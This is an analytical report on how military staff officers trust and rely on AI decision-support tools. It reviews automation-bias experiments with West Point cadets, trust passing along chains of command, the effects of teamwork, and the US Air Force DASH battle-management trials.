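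Participants who rejected correct advice may have been following a reasonable policy. The questions had two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it was no better than a coin toss. Anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have scored highest by ignoring all of it. Participants could not have known this, because the messages implied that the adviser had some competence and only the practice rounds gave feedback. The result is weak evidence of how much cadets would lose by ignoring a tool that is right 85 per cent of the time.

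The task also covers only part of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow a system without checking evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A cadet who switched to a wrong answer might have done either, since nobody recorded whether the cadet rechecked the features. The task also could not produce an error like that of the *Royal Majesty*'s crew, who missed a problem because no alarm sounded, since participants had no chance to change their answer when the adviser was silent.

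### Did training make the difference?

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI can reduce automation bias. Michael Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that training to reduce this bias "could be effective". That is a reasonable hope, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from everything else that distinguishes West Point from the public. Every cadet in it attended an institution that provides the teaching, and nobody assigned some cadets to a different course, so there was no untrained group of cadets for comparison.

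One such difference is skill at the task. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who has no idea whether an aircraft is friendly is sensible to switch their answer when an extensively tested algorithm classifies it as an enemy. The public's apparent automation bias may therefore be partly reasonable.

The researchers' model adjusts for practice scores and still finds a lower rate of error among cadets. But the practice scores are a crude measure of ability because they cover only five aircraft. Someone who guesses every time has nearly a one-in-five chance of getting at least four right, and someone whose true accuracy is 77 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of getting three or fewer. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only some of the difference in skill. The score might also reflect effort,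 if cadets took the exercise more seriously than people answering an online survey.

Another difficulty is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become familiar. The researchers point out that the aircraft task had not changed, and doubt that the average person's understanding of AI had changed much. The first point addresses the concern about ability, but how people treat AI advice could still have shifted a good deal after a few years of seeing chatbots make mistakes. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date.

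The cadets had also chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process. They were more often men (72 per cent, against 43 per cent of the public) and more likely to have studied science or engineering (59 per cent, against 36 per cent). The model adjusts for sex and includes science education in its measure of AI background, but it cannot adjust for other ways in which people who apply to West Point differ from the public. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy.

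The model's estimate for AI background fits poorly with the training explanation. If cadets resisted wrong advice because they had learned about AI, people with more AI background should have resisted it better, but the estimated effect was close to zero and not significant. West Point might have taught habits of checking that the index does not capture, or the sample might have been too small to detect the effect, but neither possibility is evidence that the lessons worked.

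According to the paper's figures, whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The researchers conclude that following bad advice and rejecting good advice may need different remedies. That would be important for course designers, but the doubts about the counting make the conclusion less secure. The researchers also call their findings limited and leave the question of what caused them to later work. Horowitz told *Defense One* that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

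### The effect of a little knowledge

The idea that education helps comes partly from the original survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They used people's answers to give each person a single score from 0 to 1 for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

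The curve comes from a formula with a squared term. If *x* is a person's score on the index, the formula changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

The squared term grows faster than the linear term, so it eventually pulls the curve down. The peak is at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the falling side of the curve depends on a fairly small group. The 16 per cent also seems to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the survey, the formula gives between 19 and 20 per cent, about the same as for people who knew nothing. The hump is statistically significant, but the drop at the expert end is probably smaller than in the headline figures.

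The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a similar index. The researchers who studied them place them further along the curve, towards good calibration, but the formula would put the average cadet almost exactly at the peak, where people rely on AI most. The raw averages, however, peak at around 0.2, which would put the cadets well past the peak. The indexes also differ slightly, because the later one gives more weight to knowledge and includes science degrees. The curve is therefore too uncertain to explain why the cadets switched less.

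It also counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so its height alone does not show whether respondents were biased or used good judgement. Better evidence comes from respondents who got fewer than three practice aircraft right. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. This suggests that people who know more about AI may be better at choosing when to follow its advice, though they may also differ in other ways, such as general education.

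Confidence in one's own ability had a clearer effect on switching. Respondents who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, and those with perfect scores after 18 per cent. The perfect scorers also gave more weight to how well the AI had been tested, switching about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing. Respondents switched about 24 per cent of the time for a well-tested human analyst, regardless of their practice scores.

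### Other military experiments

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with serving staff officers in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is *Black Box Warfare*, the study of Israeli military personnel, but it is unclear from the published summaries how many of them, if any, worked on a staff. Shereshevsky, who did the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated the participants' preference for human intelligence officers over the system, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

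The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an Israeli study that, unlike the West Point research, aimed to test whether participants deferred more to AI or to human analysts. This comparison is a better test of aversion to algorithms specifically, because a person who distrusts all advice will reject both sources equally. It is a weaker test of automation bias, because people could approve too many bad strikes from both sources and the comparison would not reveal it.

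The Israelis may have preferred human analysts, unlike the West Point cadets, because the stakes were higher. The cadets were identifying drawings of aircraft, which could harm no one, and the Israelis' aversion to machine advice was strongest when collateral damage was high. Outside the military, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgement. These differences are a reason not to assume that officers have one fixed attitude to machine advice. Shereshevsky warns against drawing too much from a single study and calls for research on the conditions that increase or decrease reliance.

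What officers do when AI advice conflicts with their own judgement probably depends partly on how much they can see for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with, for example, a rifle or a camera. Cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels of the kind image-recognition software produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

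The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets made the right decision, even when the labels were wrong. The object in the stranger's hands mattered a great deal in one of the two sets of clips. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets trusted their own eyes, and that the briefing, which warned that labels might be wrong, led them to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the clearer footage of the other set of clips, the estimated benefit of correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one.

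People can check for the rifle on the screen by looking, but a planner can check a summary of two hundred reports only by opening the reports, and it may be impossible to check a forecast of what the militia will do. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds, which suggests that they lean on advice more when their own evidence is poor. The harder rounds always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Even so, cadets' resistance to wrong advice about a visible aircraft is weak evidence of how they would treat a tool's account of something they cannot see.

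The West Point cadets also gave their answers without having to defend them to a superior. The researchers note that a headquarters could tell its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would cause errors even if no individual was biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

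## How does trust between people affect trust in the tool?

Most people who act on an AI decision tool's output hear about it from a colleague, so they have to judge the colleague as well as the output. Experiments with civilians suggest that other people's opinions and habits change how much someone relies on AI. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with military staff, and the most relevant study is a set of interviews with five German officers.

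### From the analyst to the commander

Suppose software in the evacuation headquarters marks three lorries behind the harbour as probable missile launchers and rates an attack on shipping as likely within a day. An analyst in the intelligence branch sees this first. She can examine the lorries in the satellite images and check when the satellite passed over. She also remembers that the software mislabelled a row of cement mixers as launchers last week.

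An analyst takes an assessment made with the tool to the head of her branch, a colonel with ten minutes to spare. He looks at one image and asks how sure she is. His decision depends partly on the image and partly on whether he thinks she can tell a launcher from a cement mixer and would admit that she hadn't checked. The colonel then briefs the chief of staff, who has never met the analyst and has to judge the colonel instead. The commander may hear only "we assess that the militia has moved launchers to the harbour", with no mention of the software, and so can rely heavily on the tool without having any opinion of it.

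In a hypothetical headquarters, an analyst's assessments pass through the branch chief, the chief of staff and the commander in turn, and each accepts 80 per cent of the sound assessments that reach them. If they judge independently, the share that survives is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51 per cent. The headquarters therefore loses almost half of the analyst's sound advice, even though all three people are fairly receptive.

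The same people also stop bad advice. In the table, each of them accepts only 40 per cent of unsound assessments.

| How the three people judge (invented numbers) | Sound assessments accepted, of 850 | Unsound assessments accepted, of 150 | Share of accepted assessments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 435 | 10 | 98% |
| The chief of staff and commander accept whatever the branch chief accepts | 680 | 60 | 92% |
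| All three accept everything | 850 | 150 | 85% |

If the senior officers trust the branch chief completely, they accept 245 more sound assessments and 50 more unsound ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed launcher does compared with a false alarm. The first row also assumes that the senior officers can tell good assessments from bad as well as the branch chief can, which is generous because they see less of the evidence. If they accepted 80 per cent of sound and unsound assessments alike, their checks would discard good advice without making the rest any more reliable.

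In real handovers, people may change the wording. A nervous colonel might turn "probable launchers" into "possible launchers", and a chief of staff might cut "possible" to save space on a slide.

### Traceability for the analyst, explainability for the commander

Five German G2 officers wanted the tool to give the analyst traceability, covering both the sources and the steps behind an output. For the commander they wanted explainability, meaning an understandable reason for the output. Göhler, Bornschlegl and Tzschoppe interviewed the officers in late 2022 for *Factors Affecting the Willingness to Use Decision Support Systems in a Military Context*, a paper for a 2023 NATO research conference.

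This division makes sense. An analyst who can trace the launcher assessment might discover that two seemingly separate reports came from the same fisherman. The commander has no time to trace sources and needs to hear the reasons for the assessment, which are that the lorries are the right length, arrived at night and parked beside a known militia store. A tool could list every source without explaining why they point to launchers, or give a fluent reason that no source supports.

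The officers also expected trust to grow through good experience with a tool, both their own and their colleagues'. A colleague's experience is a form of what UTAUT calls social influence, but it can also be evidence of how well the tool works, as when an analyst says "it was right about the last eight convoys." Saying "everyone here uses it" mostly puts pressure on colleagues to use it too.

These are hypotheses from five interviews. The officers were predicting what would win their trust, and people are not always good at that. The interviews also took place around the time of ChatGPT's release, so the officers probably had other kinds of software in mind. The researchers planned a quantitative test but do not seem to have published it. Göhler's publication list at Helmut-Schmidt-Universität, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, last changed in May 2024, and the interview paper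 is the only one it lists on this subject.

Explanations may not help commanders as much as the officers hoped. Balis and O'Neill describe an explanation as a story about a decision, and warn that even a compelling one may be untrue. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of software that predicts crime, tested text, visual and combined explanations on retired police officers and members of the public. Combined explanations raised the retired officers' stated trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions. Police work differs from planning an evacuation, but the retired officers were experienced professionals from an organisation with ranks, so the result is a reasonable caution for military staffs. A commander also gets the explanation from another person, whose confidence can make a weak reason sound strong.

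### Can an officer trust software as a colleague?

When the colonel considers whether the analyst is competent and honest, he is asking questions from the best-known account of interpersonal trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman set it out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). On their account, a willingness to be vulnerable to another person counts as trust whether or not one can monitor or control that person. It rests on three judgements:

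- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. An analyst may be excellent with satellite images and poor at local politics.
- **Benevolence** is goodwill towards the person who is trusting, beyond any selfish motive. The colonel may believe that the analyst would warn him before he embarrassed himself in front of the commander.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, such as reporting one's own mistakes.

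In practice these judgements affect one another. *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness* (Diedrich, Riccio et al., 2023) cites research on aspiring officers in which low perceived competence predicted poor peer ratings for trust, character and leadership. If staff officers think the same way, an analyst who presents a bad output from a tool could lose some of her reputation for honesty as well as skill. She would then have a reason to keep doubtful outputs to herself, even those the headquarters should know about.

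The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that trust is the wrong idea for software. She argued that engineers can build AI so that people remain accountable for it, and that we should hold those people to account when it fails. Balis and O'Neill cite her argument but keep the word "trust", partly because governments, computer scientists and ordinary users already use it to mean confidence that a system will work.

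Diedrich and colleagues go further towards treating the machine as a colleague. They start from US Army doctrine, which defines mutual trust as shared confidence among commanders, subordinates and partners that they are reliable and competent. They see trust in the act of giving up power to someone or something, and distinguish it from trustworthiness, which others can observe in a person's or system's conduct over time. The Army already asks recruits to rate one another on visible behaviour, such as preparing for tasks or being honest when it is to their disadvantage. Diedrich and colleagues argue that soldiers could judge an AI system from everyday observation in much the same way.

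A track record is better evidence than a feeling about the machine, but we can learn more from a person's good record than from a tool's. If an analyst has owned up to her mistakes for three years, a colonel can reasonably expect her to own up to one about a missile she has never seen before, because he has learned something about her motives. A tool's record may not carry over to new situations in this way. *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of software that has learned to recognise tanks from desert images and is then shown one partly covered in snow. The software will probably make a mistake, however well it did in the desert.

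This dispute is partly about the meaning of the word "trust", and a headquarters does not need to settle it. Bryson's practical point holds either way, because somebody has to answer for the tool. An officer who wonders about goodwill and integrity can sensibly ask about the people who built the tool, sold it or put its output on a slide.

### Developers and vendors

Balis and O'Neill accept that trust in a mature AI system will usually include trust in its provider. They describe five "trust points", which run from the tool's purpose to the organisation around it. They call these multiplicative, so no trust at one point means no trust overall. This is a useful warning that a better algorithm may not make up for bad data or a hostile headquarters. But they do not test the claim, and the arithmetic is doubtful, because an officer whose trust was 0.8 out of 1 at all five points would have an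 overall trust of only 0.33.

Their idea of "transitive trust", which means trusting a technology because one trusts a person connected with it, is more helpful. They report that confidence in AI decision tools in British defence was high in 2022, partly because the few users had helped to develop them or knew the people who had. It also helped that the algorithms were fairly simple and predictable.

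A retired French colonel gave an example from outside AI. When the French Army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army restored their confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute the machine had packed.

One safe landing is weak evidence about the machine. If one parachute in a hundred were faulty, the supervisor would still land safely 99 times out of 100. But the rule gave the supervisor a strong reason to look after the machine, and the soldiers could see that. They learned more about the supervisor's motives than about the fault rate. The developer of a threat-assessment tool usually takes no comparable personal risk. If the lorries turn out to be launchers, the people on the ships will suffer while the developer is safe elsewhere.

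Closer contact with developers can help users trust a tool. Balis and O'Neill say that French procurement lets certain units deal directly with AI providers and get to know them. But they expect transitive trust, where users trust a tool because they trust its designers, to weaken as tools spread and fewer users know the designers.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tried a similarly direct approach, working with companies in a series of exercises to use commercial data and algorithms for targeting. Its commander, Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, asked during a 2020 exercise, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff and colleagues observed the exercises for two years. They found that much of the expertise lay in industry, and that vendors did more than usual to run and maintain the systems.

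An officer in such a headquarters can ask an engineer why the tool struggles with snow, and may get a better answer than a manual would give. But the engineer's employer wants the contract renewed, so the engineer may have a reason to play down the tool's faults. Companies can also withdraw, and Balis and O'Neill recall that Google left a military contract in 2018 after its employees objected to the work.

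Advice on trust can come from an interested party. The RUSI paper builds on an earlier report by the defence technology company QinetiQ. In a QinetiQ document, Balis names the human element and the institution as the two largest challenges. QinetiQ sells technology to armed forces, so it has an interest in the view that the main obstacles lie with its customers. Balis may well be right, however, since an unreformed headquarters could trust its tools too much or too little.

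### Swift trust in a staff that keeps changing

The colonel may have had years to form an opinion of his analyst, but officers in a joint headquarters often have only days. *Swift trust* is the provisional trust that members of a new team place in one another based on role and reputation. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer introduced the term in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996) to explain how people who have never worked together can start on a difficult job at once. They assume their colleagues are competent, and revise their opinions as the work goes on.

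Rotating staffs depend on people trusting colleagues they don't yet know. During an operation, a new chief of staff can't spend six months finding out whether the intelligence colonel is competent. He assumes so because an armed force trained, tested and promoted the colonel. That record is evidence of competence, although the assumption will sometimes be wrong.

Swift trust in people can also spread to the tool. The chief of staff has no experience of the software, so he takes the colonel's word that it works. The colonel may have taken his predecessor's word when he arrived. After a few rotations, everyone in the headquarters could trust the tool even though nobody there has checked its results. The original good experience may also have been with an older version. Distrust could spread the same way after one bad week, even if nobody still at the headquarters remembers it.

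This is an inference from research on other temporary teams, and there is little direct evidence about tools. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment with 20 members of the public and two emergency services professionals. Each participant had a 35 to 40 minute session with two robots, which sometimes cooperated and sometimes lost communication. The researchers examined trust in the robots' capability, predictability and integrity, but not their benevolence. They studied how people come to trust a new machine they work with directly, so the findings may not apply to a chief of staff who has only heard about a tool from the colonel.

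### Does a colleague's opinion change reliance?

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) comes closest to measuring how a second person affects reliance on AI. Online crowd workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI model recommending an answer each time. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another crowd worker's judgement.

People who saw a second opinion accepted less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer and became more confident in the answers they got right. The shift away from the AI was strongest when the second opinions often disagreed with it. The independent judges in the invented table show the same trade-off, since each extra sceptic stops some bad assessments and some good ones.

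A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a human or from another AI model. This suggests that the content of the disagreement mattered more than its source. But the human was an anonymous stranger, whom participants had no reason to trust more than a machine. A colleague of three years or a general might have had more influence.

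In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance on the AI fell without an increase in wrongly rejected advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. People seem to do somewhat better when they can choose when to consult someone, although this result comes from comparing people who chose to ask with similar people who never had the chance.

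*TIP* (2023) describes a task that is closer to hearing about a colleague's good experience. Fifteen pairs of people searched for threats in a simulation, with each person using one of two drones. After each of 15 sessions, they rated their trust in both drones and in each other from 0 to 1. Partners then told each other their scores, and each person revised their trust rating for the drone the other had just used. This design tests second-hand trust directly, but asking for a new rating straight after sharing scores encourages people to change it. The revised ratings also do not show whether anyone later followed the drone's advice.

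Other people's behaviour may influence adoption more than facts about the tool. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. If officers behave the same way, a tool that many colleagues already use could spread through a headquarters faster than a more accurate one.

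Merritt, Sinha and colleagues instead compared human and automated advisers in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. People screening X-ray images received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they relied too little on both. The West Point cadets similarly tended to keep their own answers whether an AI or a human analyst disagreed with them.

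One military study in this group, *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), examined how novices and experts in a French military setting choose between help from a human and help from an AI. The human and the AI are alternatives in that study, but in the chain from analyst to commander, the human presents the AI's output and may vouch for it. No published military experiment seems to have varied what a trusted colleague or a superior says about a tool and then measured whether officers followed the tool's advice.

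### Blame for following advice and for overriding it

An officer may also rely on a tool, or ignore it, because of what others will say if things go wrong. Kornowicz and colleagues studied the regret that follows a bad result. They asked participants in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who had to write a market analysis. Each read one of eight versions of a story in which the employee sees a superior or colleagues usually consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee then follows that example or goes against it, and the client complains about the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice.

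Regret was higher when the employee had gone against the usual practice, and higher after choosing the AI than after choosing the analyst. The extra regret about AI was smaller where using AI was normal. Participants also blamed technology less than they blamed people, which increased their regret after choosing the AI. A likely reason is that a senior analyst who gives bad help can share the blame, while a person who chose to use software has to take all of it.

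Regret did not differ significantly between participants whose example came from a superior and those whose example came from colleagues. This is weak evidence about a headquarters, where a superior can give orders and write evaluation reports. The participants also did not make the choice themselves, and a disappointed client is a mild outcome compared with a sunk ship. The experiment measured regret after failure, so it shows a possible motive for copying others but not how often people do so.

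A simple calculation shows how strong that motive could be. Suppose the only answers are "launchers" and "no launchers", and the analyst disagrees with the tool. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the tool is right in this case, taking her own view into account. Let *F* be the blame she expects for following wrong advice and *O* the blame for overriding correct advice. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will follow the tool when

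(1 − *p*)*F* < *pO*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *O*).

If following wrong advice and overriding correct advice would bring her equal blame, she follows the tool whenever *p*, her estimate of the chance that it is right, is above 0.5. If following wrong advice brings four times as much blame, she follows it only when *p* is above 0.8, so she would reject it in the disputed boat cases, where it was right 71 per cent of the time. If overriding correct advice brings four times as much blame, she follows the tool whenever *p* is above 0.2, even when she thinks it is probably wrong. These ratios are invented, but they show that fear of blame can make someone with perfectly calibrated trust appear to have algorithm aversion or automation bias.

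Whether people are blamed more for following the tool or for overriding it probably depends on what is normal in their headquarters. Where everyone uses the tool, "I followed the system" is a good excuse, and the system's records may make an override easy to find after a disaster. Where senior officers don't take the tool seriously, anyone who followed it has to explain why.

Pfaff and colleagues argue that when people hand over control to a machine, they give up some responsibility, which weakens accountability and gives others a reason to distrust both the machine and the people who use it. If a chief of staff suspects that a colonel will blame the software when an assessment turns out wrong, he has a reason to discount the colonel's next assessment too, even if the colonel wrote all of it himself.

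## How does teamwork change whether and how a tool is used?

Officers who plan together may ask one another for help before they ask an AI decision tool. In a trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, students often talked to colleagues instead of using the tool. This can be sensible, because a colleague may know things that nobody has written down, but the team may also just discuss what everyone already knows. There seems to be no published military study that measures whether planning teams make better plans with such a tool.

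### The Marine Corps trial

The college ran five planning exercises in its 2024–2025 academic year, and in four of them a small number of students had access to a language model. In *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate of the college, drew lessons from student surveys and from the vendor's records of how often people used the tool.

Students used the tool most in the early steps of planning, especially mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu explain this by distinguishing divergent thinking, which produces new ideas, from convergent thinking, which organises and narrows them. At the start, a team planning an evacuation wants a long list of things that could go wrong, and it can cross out bad suggestions. Later, the team needs one timetable that fits the tides, and a plausible mistake does more harm.

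The students who kept using the tool in later steps reported getting better answers. Practice may have helped them, but people who were already getting good answers were also more likely to continue.

Students also used the model more outside their own speciality. An artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. He expected it to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the advanced parts of his own. This was reasonable, but it led him to use the tool where he was least able to spot its mistakes. A novice supply planner may not notice a fuel estimate ten times too low that a supply officer might spot in seconds.

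Many students were enthusiastic at first, but most had little experience with language models, struggled to get useful results and became frustrated. They naturally turned to one another to settle questions and improve their work.

The trial can't show which of these influences mattered most. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialities and saw little need for the model. They also had more colleagues to ask, and some may have lost interest by then. Chapa and Cantu do not publish the number of users or queries, or any comparison of plans made with and without the model. The vendor's records could show that somebody used the tool, but not whether its answer improved the plan. Chapa and Cantu recommend redesigning planning teams around the tool, with set checkpoints for using it, but the trial did not establish that more use would have produced better plans.

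### When is a colleague the better source?

Asking a colleague is usually quick. Suppose a planner needs to know how many buses an hour the road to the border can carry. Asking the engineer at the next desk takes two minutes of each person's time, or four minutes in total. Writing a prompt, reading the answer and checking its sources takes the planner 15 minutes. If the engineer is right 80 per cent of the time and the checked answer is right 90 per cent of the time, using the tool takes 11 minutes longer per question and prevents an average of one error in every ten questions. The tool is worth using if an error would cause more than 110 minutes of extra work (11 ÷ 0.10). With these invented figures, the planner should ask the engineer for a rough sketch and use the tool when a mistake could strand a convoy.

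The planner also has to know whom to ask. Psychologists use the term *transactive memory* for a team's knowledge of who knows what. An officer who remembers that a captain in civil-military cooperation once lived in the port city can go straight to her. Members of a new team may not know this about one another, so an officer may ask whoever sits nearest instead of using the tool. If nobody nearby knows the subject, the tool would have been a better source.

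Conversation also helps build *shared mental models*, which are similar understandings of the task and of what each member will do. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two formal briefings that US Army units use for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out their part. Madison and colleagues partly blame the lack of face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, when an American aircraft attacked a Marine unit.

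The engineer can also learn from a question about buses that the planner is considering the road, but not if the planner asks the tool privately.

But teams often fail to pool what their members know. Researchers study this with a *hidden profile* task, in which each person has some information the others lack and the group can find the best option only by combining it. In this invented example, three officers choose an evacuation route by counting each route's advantages.

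| Route | Advantages all three know | Advantages only one officer knows | Advantages each officer sees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Airfield | 1 | 3 (one each) | 2 | 4 |

All three officers initially prefer the harbour, although the airfield has more advantages. They will discover this only if they each share what only they know, and groups tend to spend more time on information that everyone already has. The team's shared files contain three advantages for the harbour and one for the airfield, so a language model given only those files would probably recommend the harbour too, which would give the team no new information.

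A model might help more by managing the discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 online groups of three a hidden profile task about hiring an academic. A model sent private messages to each member in some groups and wrote to the whole group in others. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives when people seemed to be agreeing too soon, but it was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help, and in 26 of the 46 groups with each kind of help.

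Groups that received shared messages revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 in groups with private messages and 1.7 in groups without help. The difference between shared and private messages was not statistically significant, and the two kinds of help produced equally good decisions, but participants found the shared version more usable.

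The improvement in decisions may partly reflect greater agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so persuading a single dissenter could raise the score without changing the majority's view. Groups with the model's help were much more likely to vote unanimously.

A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), had a less encouraging result. In it, 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups shared more information when a language model facilitated the discussion, but neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions. Alsobay used an older model, larger groups and a different task, any of which could explain the difference. Neither experiment involved rank. A public message asking a quiet member to speak might work well among strangers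 online but badly when a captain is being asked to speak in front of a general.

### One operator or the whole team

When only a few members of a team have a tool, they choose the questions, see the answers first and decide what to pass on. Their colleagues may not know whether these users asked a leading question or left out a warning.

The US Army's Command and General Staff College made an AI tool part of everyone's work in its November 2025 wargame. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), the college's official account, reports that 32 students in two staff groups had two hours of instruction beforehand. In each turn, they entered information about their courses of action into an AI agent and reviewed about a page and a half of output. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a wargame that uses dice. Using the agent in every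 turn made it hard for conversation to displace the tool the way it had among the Marines, but the number of turns does not show how much the students learned or whether the outcomes were realistic.

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and two students at the same college, describes another wargame. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power and that the enemy would fall to 40 per cent. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model had given weight to air support and artillery, which the staff had unknowingly assumed would have little effect. When they reran the turn with both weakened, the battalion's figure fell to 55 per cent.

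According to the paper, the model's original logic was sound. But the reruns show only that its estimates moved in a sensible direction, and they could still be wrong about the size of the effect. The staff did find an unstated assumption, which they might have missed if one person had quietly rejected the result. They also found that detailed prompts tilted outcomes towards friendly forces. If a single operator writes the prompts, the whole team may be discussing an answer that the operator has unintentionally biased.

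Requiring people to use a tool together can also make their work worse. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap. Half the pairs had to hold an online discussion and then have Microsoft's Copilot draft a plan from the transcript. The other half could use Copilot however they liked. Of the 97 pairs who had to follow the procedure, 71 produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 who didn't. Their average scores were 10.7 and 15.6 out of 22, respectively.

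Some of this gap may have other causes. The pairs following the procedure worked in the afternoon and the other pairs in the morning, and the AI that graded the plans favoured longer documents. Many pairs also had trouble meeting online. This problem could also arise in a headquarters, where officers work in different buildings and on different networks, and a compulsory joint session could take time away from the plan.

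A team may not need a separate tool for every member. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which teams with several AIs performed no better than teams that shared one. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) hypothesizes that private AI sessions could affect how well team members stay aligned. Planners who each received different answers might find it harder to agree on a plan, or they might contribute more ideas.

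### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas with AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat. These managers work under greater time pressure than most planning teams. In 2025, five software teams took part in DASH 1 and seven in each of DASH 2 and DASH 3. In each experiment, one team came from the Air Force's battle laboratory and the rest came from companies. Canadians took part in DASH 1, and Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3.

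Henley's official account of DASH 1, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), describes a comparison in which battle managers completed a combat scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews with and without machine help, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results of DASH 3.

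| Experiment | Task | Speed | Number of options | Errors or validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from an attack to a rescue | Average decision time fell to a seventh with the tools | Software produced three times as many valid options | Software and human errors about equal |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Software took under 10 seconds | Software produced 30 times as many | Software and human accuracy about equal |
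| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Plan sequences of actions, such as an attack from several directions | Software took under a minute and people about 19 minutes | No figure published | 97% valid for the best software, 48% for people |

Officials chose to release these initial results without the number of trials or the underlying data. Only the sevenfold fall in decision time clearly describes people and software working together. Most of the other figures compare the software's output with the people's, which shows how good the software was but not how the crews used it.

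The comparisons also have weaknesses. In DASH 1, battle managers worked without the tools first, so practice could explain part of the seven-fold improvement, though probably not all of it. The DASH 3 figures compare the best software with typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare average software with typical crews, or the best software with the best crew.

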